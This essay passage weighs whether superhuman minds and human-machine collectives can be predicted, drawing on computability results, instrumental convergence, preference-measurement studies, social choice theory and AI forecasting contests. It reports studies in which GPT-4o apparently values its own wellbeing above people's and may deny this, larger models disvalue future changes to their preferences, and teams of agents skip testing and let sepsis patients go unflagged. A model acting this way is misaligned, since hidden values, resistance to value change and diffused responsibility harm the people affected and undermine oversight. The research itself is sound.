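The proof rules out a person who predicts every decision correctly, but not one who predicts 99 out of 100, because the remaining decision could account for the superior intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability in his sense allows statistical predictions that do better than chance. But the proof doesn't show how many decisions must be unpredictable, which could be one in a million or nearly all of them. The same four steps would also prove that a club player can't fully predict a grandmaster, even though club players know a great deal about grandmasters.

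The second and third steps hold only where copying someone's decisions amounts to being as clever as they are. A man may predict exactly when his wife, a champion player, will stop for tea, but stopping at the same moment would not make him play any better. A person who ran a copy of the superintelligence could also match its decisions, but we would hardly call that person as smart as the machine.

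Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This is reasonable for the agent's actions, but surprise at the results shrinks as the difference grows. If chess players never drew, a win between equal players would carry one bit of surprise, while a win by the stronger player would carry 0.14 bits with a rating gap of 400 points and 0.014 bits with a gap of 800.

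Yampolskiy concludes that people can never make AI completely safe but can make it safer. Foreseeing a result doesn't necessarily enable people to prevent it. He takes up the idea of "strong cognitive uncontainability", where an agent wins by using options that people couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand even after glimpsing them. A tenth-century garrison might know that an enemy from the twentieth century wants its castle, but it would strengthen the gate because it couldn't foresee an attack by aircraft. He also notes that a system can surprise people by searching where they don't look, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

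### Programs without shortcuts

Yampolskiy cites two results about computation as related to his own. One is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property that concerns what they do, such as printing the word "yes" at some point, and others lack it, no method can correctly tell for every possible program whether it has that property.

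A method that could always tell whether a program will print "yes" would be implausibly powerful. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and print "yes" if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Applied to this program, the method would settle a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742, and it would settle countless others in the same way.

Rice's theorem is about all programs together, and people can still prove things about particular ones. Anyone can check that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never print "yes" by reading it. Engineers have proved far more demanding properties of real software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The theorem also doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. It applies even to the simplest programming languages, as long as they are general enough, and a superintelligence trying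 to predict other programs would face the same limit. So it can't explain why minds should become unpredictable when they overtake people. It does imply that nobody will ever write a test that correctly sorts every possible AI into safe and unsafe.

The other result is what Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, calls computational irreducibility. Some processes have shortcuts. If a coin lies heads up and turns over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn. In an irreducible process, the quickest way to find the state after a hundred steps is to carry out all hundred. If a mind's thinking is irreducible, nobody, including the mind itself, can reach its conclusions without going through the steps, so this too is a limit on all predictors.

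A system can be irreducible in its details but predictable in outline. Yampolskiy quotes the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life in which every cell follows a simple rule. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable in a coarse-grained description. They do this by finding a simpler system that reproduces the large-scale behaviour and leaves out the small-scale details.

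In one simple example, each cell in a row is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white. From most starting rows, this rule produces a jumble that looks random. But every solid black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step, and new stretches of three or more cells never form. If the longest stretch in the first row has 101 cells, then fifty steps later no stretch will have more than two. We can predict this without working out any of the rows, but to find out which cells will be black, we have to follow the rule through all fifty steps.

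This is encouraging for forecasters, but they can't choose which features turn out to be predictable. The rule above doesn't help someone who wants to predict the colour of one particular cell. People would most want to know whether a superintelligence will leave them alive and free, and neither physicist's work implies that this is one of the predictable features.

### The goal the forecaster has to know

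We can predict that a much stronger chess player will win only if we know that both players want to win. Yudkowsky writes that he can predict the result because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals. Without that knowledge, we can't predict the outcome from skill. Suppose a player has an 800-point rating advantage but there is an even chance that he has taken a bribe to lose. His expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.5, the same as for two equal players. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know where a skilled driver is going can expect him to get there but can't predict where the trip will end.

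The goal also has to stay the same for as long as the forecast runs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) respond to the claim that superintelligent systems are "inherently unpredictable". They distinguish a system's plans, which may be impossible to foresee, from properties of the outcome, which become easier to foresee as the system gets more powerful. But they are describing a system that pursues "some fixed goal".

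So the reply refutes strong unpredictability only for a mind whose goals are steady and known. For any other mind, we can predict only that it will probably get whatever it wants. Bostrom's idea that values determine the course of the future depends on the same two conditions.

### Means that suit many goals

People may be able to guess some of the steps a mind will take even if they don't know its final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of explorers who land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes with superconducting cables running between them. They don't know what the structure is for, but they can infer that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with almost any goal. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds would both benefit from good cables.

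Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals will pursue similar means. Bostrom (2012) paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality means that a forecaster can't deduce a mind's goals from its intelligence, but convergence still lets the forecaster say something about its behaviour. In an article on the IEET site, the philosopher John Danaher says that convergence makes superintelligent AIs "slightly more predictable".

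The thesis holds for most goals, but it has exceptions. A machine that aims to make paperclips without superconductors, for example, won't build superconducting cables. The thesis is also more reliable for broad means than for narrow ones. Paying Arbital's author $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but it isn't a good plan when someone else sells a ticket for $400. Likewise, "obtain more energy" is a better forecast than "burn coal", since a smarter mind may know a better source.

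Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the thesis mathematically. They divide a universe into regions, give an agent a fixed score for each possible state of each region, and let it choose the plan with the highest total. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. Suppose the agent cares only about computing digits of pi in one region and is indifferent to a desert in another. Solar panels in the desert take 5 units of energy to build and later yield 8. If the agent has 5 unused units, adding the panels to any plan leaves it with 3 more units and never lowers its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that this holds for such additions in general. They argue that an agent will therefore take resources from places it doesn't care about unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. In their model, it will also trade with others, but only while it gains more from trading than from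 taking what they have by force.

Their agent searches without tiring and always finds the best plan. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines an agent called Sia who is also perfectly rational, but he starts from her desires, which he assumes are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. He then asks which choices she is more likely than chance to make.

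Gallow finds that Sia will tend to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to prefer choices that give her more choices later on. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He also points out that the usual argument overlooks that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources would only delay her.

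Much of the disagreement comes from how people count goals. Arbital counts those that a short computer program can express, and suggests calling a strategy convergent if it suits at least 90% of them. Most such goals follow a pattern, like "more paperclips are better". Gallow counts every way of assigning a value to each possible state of the world, so Sia may love a world with a trillion paperclips and hate one with a trillion and one. Extra metal is much more useful to a mind whose goal follows a pattern. Engineers don't pick a machine's goals at random from either set, and Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task will want to do that task. Anyone who knows about the training may have better evidence than either count provides.

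### Whether AI models have steady preferences

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI models meet the condition. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

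From the answers, they estimated how much each model values each outcome. Their method treats the value of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so if the method works, 500 means and 500 variances predict a great many choices that nobody has asked about.

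It worked better for larger models. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random but stuck to its choices would do this in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models did it in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average value of its possible results.

Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had values more similar to one another's, which the researchers suspect is because developers train them on much of the same text. A forecaster who has measured the values of one large model therefore knows something about those of the next.

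The measurements also revealed values that nobody had intended. The estimates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. So a model's values can be steady and still unknown to its users, though anyone willing to ask it thousands of questions can uncover them.

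Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models placed less value on futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, especially when that preference was strong. This agrees with Gallow's finding that a rational agent leans towards keeping its desires, though Mazeika's team says it doesn't show that models actively resist change. People can also change a model's values by retraining it. The team trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to situations not covered in training.

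All this evidence concerns stated preferences. Choosing between two sentences has no consequences for a model, and since it had to answer "A" or "B", it couldn't say that it had no preference. The museum question is closer to a real decision, but the model still answers only in words, and in up to 40% of such cases the largest models didn't pick their supposed favourite. That is too inconsistent for the kind of forecast we make about a chess champion, which assumes that the champion is trying to win every game.

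### Errors that point in no direction

An agent may want the same thing all day and still pursue it badly. Alexander Hägele, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what happens when models fail. A model might fail because it consistently aims at the wrong thing, or because it does something different every time. They separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

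error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". Suppose a robot is meant to park at the zero mark, but it stops at −1 on one attempt and at 9 on another, so its average is 4. The squared bias is 16 and the variance is 25, so the error is 41 and the incoherence is 25/41, or 61%. A robot that always stopped at 4 would have an incoherence of zero, and its stopping point would be predictable.

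Hägele and colleagues tested three models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the openly available Qwen3 family, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this. Among answers to the same science question, the longer ones were much less coherent, though about as often correct.

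The effect of size depended on the task. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. In a separate test, they trained small models to imitate each step of a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

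A rising share of scattered errors doesn't make a model harder to predict overall. Consider two imaginary models on one task:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The larger model's errors are less coherent, but its results are closer to the target and vary less, so a forecaster should prefer to bet on it. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions.

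Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Knowing a system's goals helps little in predicting accidents, but accident rates are useful. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Such estimates depend on records of past failures, which a new kind of mind doesn't have.

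Averaging reduces the scatter. When the researchers pooled the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. If the parking robot could average 25 attempts, its variance would fall from 25 to 1, and it would stop close to the 4 mark. But a model that acts in the world often gets only one attempt. An agent can't average an email it has already sent with 31 other attempts, so its errors can build up over a long task.

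The study provides less evidence about models with goals of their own. It measures bias as distance from the right answer, and a hidden goal has little chance to affect the result of a science quiz. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single right answer, the researchers could measure only how much the replies varied. They also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. Where training rewards something else, they worry that answers will vary less as models improve, while the error caused by the reward remains. Such a model would reliably pursue the wrong thing, which someone could predict if they knew exactly what the training had rewarded.

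## Whether a collective's future ideas and values can be foreseen

The chess spectator and the airport passenger can predict a result because they already know the goal. Under the prediction-based account of the singularity, the new minds' goals, ideas and values are themselves unpredictable, so a forecaster can't take any of them as given. A global brain would be even harder to foresee, because its forecasters would be part of it.

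### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, made the best-known argument that nobody can foresee future ideas. His target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws and that scholars who find them can predict its course. Marxists were his chief example. The argument appears in the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*:

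1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The argument depends on its second step, that we cannot predict future knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", and gives the internet as an example. Anyone who had clearly understood in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work would already have invented it, at least on paper. Mises Wire restates the point as a contradiction. If we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would have it now, so it would not be future knowledge.

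The contradiction arises only for someone who predicts an idea in full. In 1900 a mathematician could predict that somebody would one day prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers from around 1637, without knowing the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in 1994. Dmitri Mendeleev could predict in more detail. In 1871 he used a gap in his periodic table to predict an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, whose values are 69.7 and 5.9. Mendeleev could do this because his table already implied most of the answer. He could not foresee from it quantum mechanics, which later explained the table's structure.

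Popper's conclusion also goes further than his premises support, since forecasters can predict parts of history, such as population size, without knowing what scientists will discover. Popper allowed that social scientists can predict what will follow under stated conditions.

A more serious problem for the prediction-based account is that Popper's argument applies to every period of history, so it can't distinguish a singularity from other periods any better than the forecasting failures of the industrial revolution could. A printer in 1500 could not have stated Newton's laws of motion, but he could have learned them from a teacher. Vinge expected ideas that people could not understand even with help, and Popper offers no argument for that.

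Popper also argued that no predictor can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, whether it is a person, a calculating machine or a society of predictors that exchange information. A teacher can predict which theorems her pupil will know at fifteen because she already knows them, but nobody already knows the theorems humanity will discover. If Popper was right, a global brain could not foresee its own later ideas either, however far it surpassed the people in it. The limit would apply to every mind at the frontier of knowledge, so it would not begin with the arrival of a superhuman mind.

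### Whether a capable mind keeps its values

Popper's contradiction arises for a future proof because describing the proof in full means already having it. It does not arise for values, since an atheist can describe a monk's values without sharing them. Whether people can foresee a mind's values therefore depends on how values change, and writers disagree about that.

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent will protect its basic goals. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy the books it now wants to keep, so it has a strong reason to resist the change. Bostrom made the same argument in 2012 under the name "goal-content integrity". If they are right, a forecaster who learns a mind's basic goals early can expect them to last, even if its plans and knowledge change greatly.

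Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting a superhuman mind's motives. Its designers may have given it the goals they intended, it may have inherited human motives from a copied brain, or it may need certain means whatever its goals are. These grounds help less with a global brain. Nobody designs the whole of it, and the human motives it inherits from its members are many and conflicting. It still needs certain means, but we can't infer its goals from them.

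Both writers also allowed exceptions. An agent whose rivals can read its goals might gain by really becoming vengeful, because they would then be less willing to cheat it. Such cases could be common inside a collective, whose parts constantly deal with one another.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, and rejects the idea that a mind has one set of basic goals to protect. An organism dies if autopoiesis stops, so natural selection favoured creatures that could tell good conditions from bad ones early. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this dislike of bitterness "vicarious selectors", because they rule out harmful choices that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by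 killing the organism.

People have many of these selectors, and the situation determines which one prevails. A hungry man eats without restraint, and an hour later he remembers that he wants to lose weight. A walker who hears a twig crack may switch at once from curiosity to fear. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage because competing values check each other and let people adapt to circumstances that nobody could have predicted. A forecaster would therefore need to know which circumstances a mind will meet as well as what it values.

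Heylighen thinks language models have no such drives of their own. Users and companies keep the models they find useful, the models' goals come from the user's request, and their values come from the human text they are trained on. He concludes that the models have no motive to dominate anyone and will usually give answers readers find morally acceptable. This is close to Bostrom's prediction by inheritance, although Heylighen wrote the paper partly to refute Bostrom.

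Heylighen also argues that a mind with one fixed goal could never work in the real world. A chess game with 30 moves available at each of 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways, and no machine could check them all. Any workable mind must ignore almost all its options, and he thinks it needs a broad set of values to choose which ones. He argues that a model trained on human writing would never generate the option of feeding people into a paperclip factory.

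The numbers are right, but Deep Blue is a counterexample to the inference. It examined about 200 million positions a second, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and its only goal was to win. A mind can use rules of thumb to ignore options and still have a single goal. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world, unlike politics or business. The preference experiments by Mazeika's team are also evidence against his inference, because larger models had more consistent preferences.

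The paper repeats Heylighen's view that networks of people and machines will drive the coming change, not a mind that improves itself in isolation. This time he does not predict what the resulting global brain will value, and says only that people and AI will cooperate better the more closely their values agree.

He does forecast that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour those that copied themselves best. They could then develop values of their own and compete with people for electricity. On this account, someone who wants to foresee a system's values should find out what decides which versions of it survive.

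### Experiences that change what people value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul studies change that begins with a person's own choice. She asks the reader to imagine an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love their new lives, and that no human can understand what being a vampire is like. The reader can't imagine the life well enough to judge it, and would judge it by different values afterwards. Paul thinks having a first child is a real case of the same kind, because parents learn something they could not have learned any other way and come to care about different things.

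People usually make a big decision by imagining how each option would turn out and asking which they would prefer. In Paul's cases they can't imagine the outcomes, and it is unclear whether their present or their later preferences should count. She suggests that they can still choose rationally if their aim is to discover what the new life will be like.

Paul's argument concerns the person who has to choose, and an outsider may be better able to predict how that person will change. A sociologist who has surveyed 10,000 new parents can predict fairly well how a couple's priorities will shift, even if she has no children and doesn't know what having them is like. But she needs the survey, and the first people to join a global brain would have no equivalent. People who joined after millions of others could consult the records of earlier members.

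The offer to become a vampire also shows a difference between people and the agents Omohundro described. An agent that protected its goals would refuse, because as a vampire it would pursue different ones. People knowingly have children, emigrate and convert to new religions, even though these choices can change what they value. The values of a collective that includes people may therefore drift for reasons unrelated to machines.

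### Three judges and two verdicts

Even if a forecaster knew every group member's values and opinions, and these never changed, the group's opinions could remain undetermined. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. Legal doctrine requires them to find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
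|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet most accept that there was a contract, most accept that the defendant broke it, and most deny that he is liable. He goes free if the court votes only on liability, but he is liable if it votes on the two grounds and draws the conclusion from them.

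A court that voted on the questions one at a time, and treated its earlier answers as binding, could reach three different positions depending on the order of the questions, even though the judges' opinions stayed the same. If it voted first on the contract's validity and the breach, it would have to find the defendant liable. If it voted first on validity and liability, it would have to conclude that he never broke the contract. If it voted first on the breach and liability, it would have to conclude that there was no valid contract.

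The hospital, school and park example showed that members' wishes can form a circle. List and Pettit's problem concerns what a group believes and the reasons it gives, so it can arise even when nobody disagrees about what they want. They prove that it doesn't depend on majority voting. They ask for a rule that turns the members' judgments into group judgments and meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and logically coherent.
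- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each one depends only on who supports it.

No such rule can also guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and coherent. Of the three judges, two believe that there was a contract, two believe that he broke it, and two believe that these claims are not both true. Each claim has two supporters, so an even-handed rule must treat all three in the same way. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, it rejects all three, but rejecting the third means accepting the first two, so the group contradicts itself again. List and Pettit prove the same result for every group of two or more.

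In another of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electric shocks. Each thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of the three, so every point has two supporters but nobody supports the sacrifice. If the group votes point by point, it approves a sacrifice that all its members reject. A forecaster who had polled them only on the sacrifice would have been certain that the group would reject it.

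Groups give something up to avoid incoherent judgments, and a forecaster who knows how a group does this can predict its judgments again. Some groups let a chairman decide, so the forecaster only needs to know his opinions. Others vote on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows from them. If the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand at one end, majority voting produces coherent judgments, which are those of the person in the middle.

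A group may also accept only claims that win a very large majority and leave the rest undecided. To guarantee consistency on k connected questions, the majority must exceed (k − 1)/k, which is two thirds for three questions and 99% for a hundred. A planetary collective would face far more than a hundred connected questions, so it would leave most of them open or settle them some other way.

### Groups of AI agents that agree on a name

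Experiments with AI agents show how much a group can differ from its members. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds and did not know they were in a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either one of three Llama models from Meta or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

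Every group settled on a single letter, although each agent had reason to agree only with its current partner. For three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds of the whole population. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement just as fast.

The groups favoured some letters over others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues ran tests with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, showing no detectable preference. Agents nearly always repeated a choice that matched their partner's and nearly always switched after one that didn't. After two failures in a row, however, they favoured M. Agents that had played M and then Q, and had met the opposite letter each time, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. Those that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45.1%. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M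 in the third round was 56.3%. M then appeared more often in successful rounds, which led agents to repeat it.

Testing agents one at a time, without memories, would have missed this preference, but someone who had watched several groups play could usually have predicted M. The group's choice is therefore hard to deduce from its members but fairly easy to learn from other groups.

The team also tested how firmly a group held to its choice by adding agents that always played the other letter. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents that had settled on the weaker letter, a single such agent, or 2% of the group, was enough to convert the rest. Llama 2 groups required as many as 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any pressure. In similar experiments with people, about 25% was enough. A forecaster therefore has to find out how firmly a particular group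 holds to its choice before predicting whether dissenters will change it.

### Teams that are less careful than their members

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents a hypothetical choice with lives at stake. The agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and every patient whose sepsis is missed dies. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average.

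Nobody can do both. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27. Treating only those and discharging the other 73 costs $1,445 per patient. Whoever writes the program has to decide how much to spend on saving lives.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. A manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. In another task, the agents built a program that picks 50 news articles to recommend, and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Each combination of model and set-up typically had about 30 runs. The table shows how far the average team fell below the single agent, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the other.

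| Model (all from Anthropic) | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The most capable model had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. Testing a model alone therefore didn't reveal how a team of its copies would behave, and neither did testing a team on a different task.

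Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and more likely to treat any harm they noticed as somebody else's job. On the sepsis task, the single agent's estimated lead over the team fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

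That estimate may be too favourable to the explanation, because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had turned out. On the news task the link was clear for only one model. Even so, the sepsis result shows a group acting as though it valued lives less than its members did, without any agent changing its values. Heylighen's claim that models absorb human values from text may be true of every coder on the team and still be a poor guide to what the team produces.

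Both experiments were much smaller and simpler than a global brain would be. The largest group had 200 agents, and humanity is about 40 million times larger. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, whereas a global brain would combine many models with people, who differ far more. The naming game paired agents at random, but real networks have neighbourhoods and hubs. The agents also had nothing at stake, and their values did not change.

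The experiments show that a group can have tendencies that no test of its separate members would detect. They also show that foreseeing those tendencies takes many runs of the same group. Ashery's team could restart each group up to 40 times and count the results, but the world will form a global brain at most once.

### Shaping what nobody can predict

People might not need to foresee a collective's values if they can influence them while it forms. Srinivasan's team tried this on a small scale. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. Teams did better when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program and one coder also had the authority to change anything that threatened them. On the sepsis task, teams with both measures scored about 32 points higher than ordinary teams, and in most other cases they came close to the single agent.

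Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, apply a similar idea to society, which they see as a superorganism shaped mostly by the interactions among its members and much less by what each member is like. On this view, it matters little whether its future members are people, cyborgs or machines. They describe a singularity as impossible to grasp, much less predict, and focus instead on the process leading towards it, which they think has a direction people can understand and influence. They want many worldviews that can borrow from one another, with temporary coalitions in place of fixed hierarchies such as nation-states.

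Their plan could prevent one bad set of values from taking over, but it would make the outcome harder to predict, for the same reason as with the two drivers at the one-lane bridge. Anyone could also use it, and the 2% of agents who converted a group could have been vandals as easily as reformers. Influence over a collective's values helps people foresee them only if those with the most influence want roughly the same thing.

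### Forecasting by groups and machines

Forecasters are also improving, partly because they now include AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another set of questions. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

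Adding more forecasters is not enough to ensure better forecasts. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Weak bots lower the average score, and bots built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If each forecaster's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation 0.5, the average of n forecasts has variance 0.5 + 0.5/n. This is 0.55 for ten forecasters and 0.502 for 274, and it cannot fall below 0.5 however many are added.

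These contests also cover short periods. Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions in its spring contest, all about events due between January and May 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objects that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is a fivefold gain in range, and another fivefold gain would extend it to about four years. The questions ask only which of several known outcomes will happen, not what new ideas will emerge or what a mind that doesn't exist yet will value.

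Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose a system for forecasting over much longer periods. Anyone, human or machine, could register a forecast, and software would link the forecasts and run them together in large simulations. A user could ask what rush-hour traffic in Beijing will be like on 5 July 2050, or what would follow from a new source of energy. Since forecasters would otherwise have to wait until 2050 to be rewarded, the system would also give interim rewards, based on early indicators and on how each forecast compares with other people's. Nobody has built the system, and the proposal contains no test of whether it would work.

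The system would be part of a global brain, so Popper's limit on self-prediction would apply to it. It could simulate the effects of inventions that someone had already described, but not of those that it or its users had yet to think of. Zhang and colleagues also warn that similar AI forecasters may share blind spots, and that whoever runs the system may claim to speak for a "planetary will".

Zhang and colleagues also warn that forecasts may change what they describe, as fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. Suppose the system forecasts what share of people will accept AI judges by 2050, and people are influenced by what they expect others to accept. If the final share is 30% plus half the published figure, a forecast of 60% will be accurate, and a careful forecaster can calculate that figure. But suppose people follow the crowd, so that any forecast below 50% leads to 20% acceptance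 and any higher one leads to 80%. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would both be accurate, and whoever publishes the figure decides which of them comes true. Zhang and colleagues propose that rival systems publish several scenarios side by side, and that users who lose trust in one system be able to leave with its data and rules.
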